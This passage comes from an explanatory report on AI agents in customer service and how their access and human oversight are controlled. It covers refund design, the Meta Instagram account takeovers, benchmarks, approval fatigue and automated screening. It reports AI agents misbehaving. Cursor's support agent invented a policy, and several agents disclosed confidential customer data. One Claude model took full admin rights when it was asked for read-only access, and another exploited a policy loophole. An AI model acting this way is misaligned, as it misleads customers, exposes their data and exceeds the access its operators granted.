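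The best-known court decision on contracts between programs, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), is older than the Model Law. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held, by a majority, that the contracts were valid and the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the software. The programs always gave the same output for the same input, so his intentions were a reasonable guide. Nobody writes a language model's particular decisions, so a court would have to look at something else, such as the agent's instructions or what its user knew about its past behaviour.

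A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on limits with its regular suppliers. If the supply contract requires a named buyer to confirm any order above $5,000, or any that takes the month's total above $10,000, the supplier can't easily claim to have relied on the agent alone.

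## Agents that serve customers

A customer service agent takes requests from anyone who opens the chat window, whereas an agent that places orders usually deals with suppliers the company already knows. The customer service agent also has access to records that the public cannot open.

### One conversation that ends in a refund

Suppose Anna Berg paid an online shop $80 for a coffee grinder. She writes in the shop's chat that the grinder arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery if the customer sends a photo.

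The agent first has to identify the customer, Anna. She has signed in to the shop's website, so the chat program can pass her customer number to the agent's tools, and the agent needs no further permission for this step. If she had not signed in, the agent would need permission to start an identity check, for example by having the system send a code to the phone number on her account.

It then reads her order and the courier's delivery record, so it needs read access to both. To apply the refund rules, it also has to read them, compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit and look at the photo. The agent has not yet changed anything in the shop's systems, but it has already made a judgement, because the rules may not specify whether a hairline crack counts as damage.

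If the agent approves a customer's refund, it uses its right to issue refunds in the payment system. To change a customer's delivery or email address, it needs the right to edit accounts. That right is dangerous because whoever controls an account's email address can usually receive its password resets, so changing the address can give someone else control of the whole account.

When the agent can't decide, it passes the conversation to an employee, which requires only permission to open a ticket and attach the transcript. The handover can still do harm if the agent writes "identity verified" in its note and the employee relies on that instead of checking again.

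An agent uses much the same access rights as a human representative would, but its credential normally belongs to an application and works for every customer at once.

### Answering questions and changing records

Meta's *Customer support* page distinguishes between giving a user information, guiding her through steps and taking action for her. These tasks need different levels of access. An agent can explain a shop's refund rules using only the public help pages, and it can guide a customer to the right form without access to her order. It needs read access to her records to tell her where her parcel is, and write access to send her money.

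Companies tend to advertise the ability to act on a customer's account as the improvement these agents bring. When Meta launched its support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, it promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish", usually responding in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). On Facebook the assistant could reset passwords, change privacy settings and update profiles, and Meta planned to add these actions on Instagram later. It had also begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in.

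An agent that only answers questions can still tell a customer something false, for which the company may have to pay, and if it can read customer records, it can show one person's data to another. But it can't empty an account or lock the owner out. A company that wants to start cautiously can therefore let the agent read only public pages at first, then each customer's own records, and then let it change those records, adding one type of action at a time.

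### Public requests and internal access

Unlike the shared agents that staff use, which serve people the company has hired, a support agent serves everybody, including people who are trying to cheat it and can try as often as they like. The Salesloft Drift incident showed how much a public chat tool can be connected to, since Cloudflare's website chatbot had a link to years of support cases.

The intersection rule would stop the agent from helping Anna at all, because she has no account in the shop's order database. The shop instead has to write down what a customer may do, such as read her own orders and request refunds on them, and make its tools enforce those limits.

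Much depends on who fills in the customer's name. In a weak design, the language model supplies everything that the refund tool needs:

```json
{
  "action": "refund",
  "customer": "anna.berg",
  "order": "58213",
  "amount": 80
}
```

The model took "anna.berg" from the conversation. If a stranger claims to be Anna and the model accepts the claim, the tool receives the same request as it would if Anna had written. The payment system can't distinguish the two cases, because the agent's own credential is valid in both.

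In a better design, the model supplies only the order, the amount and the reason. The shop's server adds the customer number from the signed-in session, which the model can't alter, and the refund tool checks that order 58213 belongs to that customer. The tool also sends the money back to the card used for the purchase. A stranger may still get the model to treat him as Anna, but he gains nothing because he hasn't signed in as her.

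Knowing things about a customer is weak proof of being her. Her name, postcode and order number may all be on the parcel in her hallway. A language model is also badly placed to weigh such proof, since a fluent and anxious message looks the same whether or not it is true. (Human representatives fall for this too, which is why many call centres make them complete an identity check on screen before the record opens.)

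Customers who have lost access to their accounts are hard to verify because they can't sign in. The system can send a link or code to an address or phone number that was on the account before the conversation began. If the customer has lost access to those too, someone has to examine other evidence, and an agent is poorly suited to settle the case alone.

### The Instagram account takeovers

In 2026 a support tool at Meta let strangers take control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the tool High Touch Support and describes it as "AI-assisted". Users who were locked out could ask it for a password reset link by email. The system did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account, so a stranger could receive a link for someone else's account, choose a new password and log in.

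Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting, says the breached accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Meta says the intruders could have seen private messages, contact details, dates of birth and linked accounts, but it does not know what, if anything, they read.

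The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose password had been reset through the tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek notes that some of these may have been the real owners getting back in, so the figure is a maximum. The filing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. If that is right, the weakness was in use for up to six weeks before Meta found it, and the attack that the press described over the last weekend of May may have been only the part that people noticed.

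Meta and outside experts disagree about what failed. Experts who spoke to Reuters said the attackers had persuaded the chatbot, and one of them, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, said the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Meta told Nebraska that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI, but it gave a specific account to a law officer, and the outside experts had less information.

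The remedy is the same in both versions: the server should compare the address with the one on the account and refuse a mismatch. If it had done so, it would not have mattered what anyone said to the chatbot. If Meta's version is correct, nobody had to trick the model. It was allowed to start a password reset, and everyone involved relied on a check that was not working.

Two-factor authentication did protect people. Even after the support tool let an intruder set a new password, the intruder could not log in to an account that required a second code, because the tool could not control that step.

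On the day it discovered the problem, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the reset links it had generated. Meta then required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. Jane Wong, a security researcher whose Instagram names the intruders had taken, told Reuters that she got her account back in 5 to 10 minutes. Meta says it will repair the email check before relaunching the tool, and it is reviewing similar recovery systems on its other services.

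The March announcement suggests how Meta had ranked the risks. Meta said people would keep a key role in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. It did not list giving someone access to an account, though wrongly letting a stranger in is at least as bad for the owner as wrongly locking her out.

### When the agent says something false

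A false answer can cost a company money even if the agent has no access to anything. The case usually cited is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket now and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow reductions after travel. Moffatt flew and applied in time, but the airline refused.

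The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. A company is liable for this when it carelessly tells a customer something false, and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

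The decision is well known but narrow. It came from a small claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's statement rather than an action it took. The conversation took place just before ChatGPT appeared, and the decision does not explain how the chatbot worked, but the reasoning does not depend on the technology. If anything, a company that puts a more fluent agent on its website gives customers more reason to believe what the agent says. Whether an agent can also bind the company to a contract is a separate question, and the rules are the same as for purchasing agents.

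If the tribunal had accepted the airline's defence, customers would have had to check everything a support agent told them against the company's other pages, and the agent would have been of little use. Companies can still reduce their legal risk by having the agent quote the policy page instead of paraphrasing it, and hand over any question the page does not answer.

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, had a similar problem in April 2025. It logged some subscribers out when they switched computers. One wrote to support and received a reply from "Sam", an AI agent, which said that this was expected under a new policy of one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and the logouts came from a technical fault. The answer spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and several people said they had cancelled.

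Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised, confirmed that customers could use several machines and said Cursor would label AI replies to support emails. A label warns customers to be careful but does not make the answer more accurate. Many support systems would count the conversation as a success, because the agent replied quickly and fully to a question about a real fault, and a customer who believed the reply might have left without writing again.

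### What companies report

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has published some of the best-known figures on customer service agents. In the first month after its launch in February 2024, Klarna's assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats, according to Contrary Research. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time employees. By November 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, put the figure at 853 and the savings at $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025).

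Those numbers measure workload, not how many customers got what they needed. In May 2025, a Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant "handled" two-thirds of inquiries, the same fraction as at the launch, but did not define the word. It could mean that the assistant settled the matter, or only that no employee joined the chat. The spokesperson also said that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. This is better evidence that some problems stayed solved, but it is also the company's own figure.

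Klarna also went back to hiring people. Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that the company had gone "too far" in automating customer service and that customers should always be able to reach a human. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction had not fallen, and later said it was on a par with human service. Both accounts could be true, since average satisfaction can stay high across millions of simple questions while the few customers with difficult ones get poor help.

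Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, 19% more than the $42 million it spent a year earlier. Its active users grew by 32% over the same year, to 114 million, so the quarterly cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents. That is consistent with some saving from AI agents, but the category includes more than support, and growing companies often spend less per customer anyway.

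Salesforce uses its own product, Agentforce, on its help site. In February 2025 the company reported that the agent had handled 380,000 conversations, resolving 84% of them and passing only 2% to a person. If those two groups do not overlap, the agent neither resolved nor passed on the other 14%, or about 53,000 conversations. Some of those customers presumably gave up or looked for help elsewhere. A low handover rate can therefore mean that the agent works well or that customers have trouble reaching a person.

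Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. Salesforce did not describe a retreat like Klarna's. But it sells the product that Benioff credited for the cut and had moved support staff elsewhere, so it had little incentive to say so if the agents were not ready.

Intercom, a customer service software company, charges businesses for each resolution by its agent, Fin, and so, unusually, it publicly defines what counts as one. The customer must either confirm that the answer helped or leave after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Around the end of 2025, Intercom advertised an average resolution rate of about two-thirds.

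Because that definition counts silent departures as successes, it can overstate how often Fin helps. Suppose that, out of 100 customers, 30 confirm that Fin helped, 37 leave without saying whether it did and 33 ask for a person. The reported rate is 67%. If 12 of the silent customers left because they were annoyed, Fin helped only 55. To find out, a company would have to survey a sample of the silent customers or count how many return with the same problem within a week. A buyer has a reason to check this itself because Intercom earns money from every silent departure it counts as a success.

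These figures cannot be compared with one another because the companies receive different questions, define success differently and mostly count their own results. The companies also do not separate answers from actions, so the published rates do not measure how often the agents paid a wrong refund or changed the wrong account.

### What the benchmarks test

Benchmarks make it easier to check whether an agent acted correctly, because the researchers know in advance what should have happened. Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, published *τ-bench* in 2024. It gives an agent a written policy, a database and tools to change the database, and has a second language model play the customer. The tasks are set in an online shop and an airline. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so an agent that cancels the wrong flight fails even if it explained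 the rules well.

In the first results, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half the tasks overall. In 2025 Sierra released *τ²-bench*, which added a telephone company whose customers also have to act themselves, such as by changing a setting on their phone while the agent guides them. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting 99.3% on the telephone tasks and 91.9% on the shop tasks for its model Claude Opus 4.6. With scores that high, the telephone tasks can hardly distinguish one strong model from another.

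Sierra's researchers introduced a still harder test in 2026, set in banking, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. The best models at the time completed only about a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt. Many companies have a knowledge base more like this than like the single tidy policy in the first test.

*τ-bench* also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, this is *p*ᵏ. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth would have the same average success rate, but a pass^8 of 90%.

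Suppose a customer service agent correctly refuses an invalid refund nine times in ten. Someone who makes the same request in eight separate chats has a 57% chance of getting the money at least once. Human teams have this problem too, but their members leave notes on the customer's record. The refund tool needs access to earlier refusals, or customers will get around the policy by asking repeatedly, even though the agent follows it quite well on average.

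The test measures whether an agent follows its policy, so a high score doesn't show that the agent is safe with strangers. In the original shop tasks, the policy requires the agent to identify a customer by email address, or by name and postcode. A neighbour could know these details, so the policy would be a poor one for a real shop, but an agent that accepted them could still score 100%.

It can also be hard to say what following the policy means. Anthropic described a benchmark test in which Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy ticket because the airline did not allow changes. The model found that the rules let the customer upgrade the cabin first and then change the ticket. The benchmark scored this as a failure, while Anthropic presented it as an insightful solution. An airline might agree with either view, but it would want to decide before thousands of customers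 learned of the option.

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a study by Salesforce's researchers, tested agents on a wider range of work: 19 kinds of task in sales, service and pricing, on a Salesforce test system filled with invented customers. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained everything they needed, but only about 35% when they had to ask for missing details over several turns. Those scores date from mid-2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but the drop is still relevant because customers seldom put everything in their first message.

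The same researchers tested confidentiality by asking agents for information they should have withheld, such as other customers' private details. Without special instructions, the agents almost never refused. Instructions to protect confidential data helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. Newer models may well refuse more often, but a shop doesn't have to depend on this if the tool returns only Anna's records, because the agent then has no other customer's records to reveal.

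### What a small error rate costs

Suppose a support agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and pays a wrong refund in 0.5% of them. Those 500 errors, at an average of $80 each, cost $40,000 a month.

The rate understates how often the agent's refunds are wrong, because most conversations have nothing to do with refunds. If 20,000 conversations end in a refund, 500 wrong refunds are 2.5% of the refunds the agent pays. The calculation also leaves out customers who should have received a refund and did not. Those errors cost the company nothing that month and do not appear in its accounts.

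Suppose the payment system blocks any refund above $100 unless an employee approves it. This cap would change nothing if every wrong refund were exactly $80, but refunds vary, and the same average could come from the mixture below. The last column assumes the employee catches every mistake.

| Size of wrong refund | Number a month | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 400 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
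| $150 | 80 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $800 | 20 | $16,000 | $0 |
| All | 500 | $40,000 | $12,000 |

The cap removes 70% of the loss, even though 80% of the errors remain. If the employee catches only half of the large errors, the loss is $26,000.

If 2,000 of the month's refunds are above $100, the employee has to check all of them to find the 100 wrong ones. At five minutes each, that takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A cap of $500 would require far fewer checks but would stop only the 20 largest errors, leaving a loss of $24,000.

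All of this assumes that mistakes are random, which they won't be if people find out which requests succeed. Six hundred false claims for $100 each, made in one night through different accounts, would cost $60,000, though each would be within the cap. As with purchasing agents, the company also needs cumulative limits, here for each customer and for the whole day. If it normally refunds $40,000 a day and the system stops at $60,000, the company can lose about $20,000 to false claims before an employee has to investigate. Honest customers who ask for a refund later that day will also have to wait.

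## How much of this work people check

A cap on refunds protects the shop only if an employee reviews the refunds above it. Companies use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different amounts of checking, from a buyer who approves every order to a supervisor who reads a few chat transcripts once a week.

### Four levels of oversight

It is more useful to sort the checking by when a person looks at an action, if anyone does.

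| Level | What happens | Evidence that a company works this way |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A person consents to every action before the agent carries it out | The software blocks the agent until someone consents, and the log names an approver for every action |
| Approval above a threshold | The agent acts alone up to a limit, such as an amount of money or a type of action, and needs consent beyond it | The software enforces a written limit, and the log names an approver for every action beyond it |
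| Review afterwards | The agent acts, and a person later examines all its actions or a sample | Records of how many actions people examined, how soon, and how many they corrected |
| None | The agent acts, and nobody looks unless somebody complains | Logs with no approver, and no records of any review |

One agent can work at several levels of oversight. The shop's support agent might answer questions with no check, pay small refunds that a supervisor samples later, and need approval for refunds above $100. A survey question about whether the agent has human oversight therefore has no single right answer.

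An approver's name in the log also doesn't prove that they checked the request. If a manager approves 400 requests in five minutes, the log still lists her as the approver of all 400. The number of requests people refuse is useful further evidence, though a low number may only mean that the requests were good.

The chance that a later review catches an error depends heavily on the size of the sample. Suppose an agent pays 20,000 refunds a month and a supervisor reads a random 2% of them, or 400. If the agent misunderstands one rule and pays 50 wrong refunds, the chance that none of them is in the sample is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Even if the supervisor finds one, the refunds have already been paid.

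### Measurements of agents in use

A company that runs the model behind an agent can see the agent's requests to use tools (tool calls), so it doesn't have to rely on what businesses say about themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had the model Claude read each one, along with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and judge who was involved and what could go wrong.

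By Claude's estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, looked irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound on visible human involvement. The researchers checked Claude's judgements and found it was nearly always right when it said a call had no human involved, but it sometimes judged that a human was involved when none was, for example because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. This matters a great deal for customer service, because the person in every support chat is the customer, who cannot check whether her refund follows the shop's rules. The figure can also miss human involvement, since Anthropic cannot see a buyer who later approves the agent's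 draft order in the purchasing software.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most, and the published discussion doesn't mention provisioning or procurement. Anthropic does not give the rate of human involvement for each field, and readers can infer little about any one field from the overall rate. That rate would be about the same if a person were involved in 90% of the software calls and 56% of the rest, or in 60% of the software calls and 86% of the rest.

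Counting calls also gives long tasks more weight. A programming agent that edits 300 files counts 300 times, while an agent that pays a refund in four calls counts four times.

People seem to check less as the work gets harder. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching the agent and intervening.

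That explanation is reasonable, though experienced users may also have set harder tasks that needed more correction. The explanation is less certain to hold for purchasing. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, as Anthropic acknowledges, but a wrong order or an overly broad access right produces no error message.

Later figures suggest that approval of each action is becoming rarer, at least among programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for several of its plans so that a program screens each action and a person sees only some. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, which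 people also use for office work.

### What builders say about their agents

People who build agents can describe checks that a model company cannot see. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, concentrating on 86 agents already in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. All the data date from April to November 2025, even in the version for a 2026 conference.

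Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. A small number of steps doesn't necessarily mean close supervision or low risk. The support agent in the earlier example can get from Anna's first message to her refund in four steps. If the next "intervention" is Anna's thank-you message, nobody at the shop has checked anything. Pan and colleagues use "human" and "user" interchangeably here, so some respondents may have counted a customer's reply as an intervention.

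The paper's other well-known figure, that 74% of agents rely on people to evaluate them, is based on only 31 answers, so the 74% is about 23 agents. It includes agents that experts test before release as well as agents whose work people check afterwards.

At one company in the interviews, an agent recommends a repair to a computer system and an engineer carries it out, so a person approves each action. Two teams have a second model score its confidence in each result. An expert reviews the low-confidence results before anyone uses them, and people also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This combines approval above a threshold with review afterwards. Teams whose agents deal with outsiders were especially strict, and described fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps.

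Pan and colleagues found many respondents through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied agents that had reached users successfully. Companies that deployed an agent without checks and regretted it had less reason to volunteer.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys cover more companies, but they mostly measure how widely companies use agents or how they manage credentials. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, carried out in May and June, on how much their organisations used AI agents. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least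 one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 9% in service operations and 5% in supply chain and inventory management. These are the closest categories to provisioning, customer service and procurement, but they match only loosely. IT includes much more than creating accounts, and a company can use agents to forecast inventory without letting them buy anything.

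The survey also asked organisations whether they had decided how and when a person needs to validate a model's output. A company that has a policy can answer yes even if nobody follows it.

The research firm Omdia surveyed 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America. The published summary has no figure for how much of AI agents' work people check, but it suggests there is a lot to check. According to TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents*, Omdia asked how many separate agent projects respondents were involved in, and the answer was 22, or 16 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Each project could include many agents.

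The survey that comes closest to the question is Delinea's. Delinea, which sells software for controlling access, reports answers from more than 2,000 IT decision-makers whose organisations use or are trying out AI. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* gives these results:

- 74% said that programs and agents need standing access to meet expectations about uptime.
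- 59% said they had no workable alternative to it.
- Fewer than one in three validated the activity of programs and agents in real time.
- 82% were confident that they could find the non-human accounts with access to their live systems.

The question behind the real-time figure covers ordinary programs, such as nightly backups, as well as agents, and "validate" could mean that software scans the activity. The figure therefore doesn't show how many companies supervise their agents. A company might still answer no if its buyers approve every order an agent drafts, or if it reviews all its agents' work the next morning.

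### Where the figures disagree

The figures differ most for IT work. ConductorOne, which also sells identity software, surveyed 508 IT and security leaders at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. Digital IT News' *ConductorOne Future of Identity Report Released* says 95% of the organisations run agents that perform IT or security tasks autonomously. McKinsey's figure for scaling agents in IT is 12%.

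Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions and samples. A company with a single agent that resets passwords counts toward the 95%, but it is not scaling agents. McKinsey's respondents also include people in small companies and in 97 countries. Neither figure measures how often a person approves what the agents do, and "autonomously" may mean anything from working without approval to working alone between approvals.

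Survey results also conflict on whether companies know which agents they have. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. This is hard to reconcile with the 82% in Delinea's survey, unless many people are confident they could find accounts but haven't looked. People can't supervise agents they don't know about, so if Okta is right, many answers about oversight are guesses.

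Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls had some human involvement, and Pan and colleagues found that people evaluate 74% of agents. The similarity is a coincidence, since one figure is a share of tool calls and the other is a share of agents.

Delinea, ConductorOne and Okta have an interest in these answers because customers are more likely to buy identity products if they believe that they have many agents, that the agents hold standing access and that nobody is watching them. This interest influences which questions the companies ask and which answers they put in headlines, though it doesn't make the figures false. Delinea's *Agentic AI intensifies existing identity risks in Australia* reports that 68% of respondents often give agents blanket access, then offers advice on governing identities. Omdia's interest is less direct, but BeyondTrust, another security company, distributes its report,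 and TechTarget discloses that Omdia's analysts have business relationships with vendors.

Anthropic earns more when customers let agents work for longer, so evidence that approvals are unnecessary is good for its business. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if those companies think their competitors are ahead.

### The three kinds of work compared

No published study measures all four levels for provisioning, procurement and customer service, so the table combines the usage studies and surveys with the individual cases from earlier sections. "Moderate" means that independent researchers or several named companies describe the practice. "Weak" means a vendor's claim, an experiment, a single company or evidence from related work, and "gap" means no usable evidence. No cell is rated "strong" because that would require logs from many companies.

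| Work | Approval of each action | Approval above a threshold | Review afterwards | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | **Weak.** Kiro asks before it acts by default, but it is a coding agent | **Weak.** Amazon says it now requires peer review for access to live systems | **Gap** | **Weak.** ConductorOne's 95% may include agents that people supervise |
| Procurement | **Moderate.** An expert approves final agreements at Maersk, and a person made the purchases in Project Vend | **Moderate.** Walmart lets software close deals on routine, low-margin goods | **Gap.** Matching invoices to orders could catch some errors, but there are no figures for agents | **Weak.** An Andon Labs shop agent has its own credit card |
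| Customer service | **Weak.** Pan and colleagues describe people who verify output for outside users, but give no separate figure for support | **Weak.** The same interviews mention approval at critical steps | **Gap** | **Moderate for answers**, since Klarna and Salesforce report that most chats need no employee. **Weak for actions**, where the main case is Meta's password resets |

The best evidence that people approve what agents do comes from procurement, probably because purchasing departments had approval rules long before they had agents. In customer service, many answers reach the customer without anyone at the company reading them first. This is unlikely to change, because approving each reply would save an employee little time over writing it. It is much less clear how many refunds and account changes go through without review.

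Provisioning worries me more than procurement or customer service. A customer who gets a wrong answer may complain, and a supplier will send an invoice, but people tend not to report excess access, just as they don't when employees change jobs and keep access they no longer need. Company checks therefore matter more in provisioning, but the evidence that they happen is weakest there.

### Approval fatigue

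Having a person approve each action quickly becomes impractical, though it might appear to be the safest level of oversight. Suppose a company has 50 agents and each asks for permission 200 times a day, for a total of 10,000 requests. If a person takes 30 seconds to read and decide on each one, the checking takes about 83 hours a day, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people. One person working an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each request.

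She will approve most of them without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

NIST compares reflexive approval to an attack on two-factor authentication in which someone who has stolen a password keeps triggering login requests on the victim's phone until she taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent can wear a person down in the same way, without an attacker, by repeatedly asking for access to one more tool or data source. NIST adds that reflexive approval weakens accountability, as shared credentials do, because the record attributes a decision to someone who never made it.

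The evidence on refusals mostly supports NIST. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Testing whether people notice the bad requests requires knowing which ones are bad.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

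If ten of the company's 10,000 daily requests are dangerous, approvers as alert as the average tester would stop one or two of them. Approvers who catch only 5% would have a 60% chance of letting all ten through.

The study's limits probably made the testers look worse. They had no code of their own to lose, whereas a manager who has to explain a bad order to her director may read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the automated check that it wanted to compare with human approval. But the drop during a session is what approval fatigue would produce, and the testers' lack of a personal stake does not easily explain it.

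### Keeping approval for what cannot be undone

The usual reply to NIST is that companies should ask for approval only for irreversible actions. If 0.8% of the company's 10,000 requests concern such actions, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 80 would still need approval. One person could spend five minutes on each and finish in under seven hours.

NIST points to a related remedy, having the person approve a "flight plan" for the whole task instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly engage with decisions about the whole task. But many of those rejections probably come from programmers who want a different design, so they don't show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan. A plan also helps only if software stops the agent from departing from it.

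The experiment gives the reply only limited support, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they were barely tired. Asking less often removes fatigue as a cause of bad approvals, but the person must still recognise a bad request. Maria's manager may do better than a tester, because she knows Maria and the request concerns invoices rather than shell commands. None of the experiments in these studies tested managers on access requests or purchase orders.

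Automated screening did much better on the same commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that it missed. Having a person review the commands it let through would therefore have raised the total blocked to only 943, leaving 110 unblocked. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. This is weaker evidence because users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

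One of Anthropic's internal examples closely resembles Maria's request for billing access. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The program detected the mismatch. A tired approver could easily miss it, since she would see a request about billing access and remember that somebody had asked for that. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

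It is also difficult to decide which actions count as irreversible. The 0.8% comes from traffic in which nearly half the calls were for software, and a programmer can usually restore an old version of a file. Support and purchasing agents send messages and commit money all day, which is often harder to undo. If 10% of the company's requests were irreversible, people would have 1,000 to approve, which would take more than eight hours even at 30 seconds each. Access rights are also hard to classify. An administrator can remove Maria from the wrong group in a minute, but she will still know the salaries she has read. The six agencies' rule suits such cases better because it also requires approval for high-impact actions.

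Requiring approval for a short list of harmful actions is still worthwhile, provided the approver has time, understands the request and did not make it herself. A company can measure how well this works, as Anthropic's researchers did, by occasionally adding a harmless but plainly wrong request to the queue and counting how often someone refuses it. Such a request might be an order for 4,000 headsets for an office of 45.

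## How an agent's access can be narrowed and withdrawn

Software can refuse any request that exceeds the agent's permissions, including a bad one that a human approver would miss because it looks reasonable. Narrow permissions also limit the harm when hidden instructions mislead the agent, as SpruceID, a digital identity company, argues.

Suppose Karim, who works on the shop's support team, receives Anna Berg's request for an $80 refund and asks an agent in the help desk software to pay it. The shop could give that agent a permanent key that can refund any order, or it could use the controls below, each of which prevents a different misuse of the agent's access.

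| Control | What the shop uses it for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Identify the running agent | Published specifications, with open-source software |
| Agent registers from Microsoft and Okta | List the agent and its owner | Commercial products |
| DPoP | Make a stolen token useless without its key | Finished internet standard (RFC 9449, 2023) |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Limit the permission to one refund | Finished internet standard (RFC 9396, 2023) |
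| Transaction Tokens | Keep that limit when another agent takes over | Draft |
| Cross App Access | Let the identity provider decide which applications may connect | Draft, with early products and an optional MCP extension |
| Shared Signals | Tell applications that an account has lost its access | Finished specifications (2025) |

A finished standard helps the shop only if the shop's payment system supports that standard. NIST says that even the older idea of just-in-time access, which grants a right only while it is needed for a task, is not yet widely used.

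### An identity and an owner for the agent

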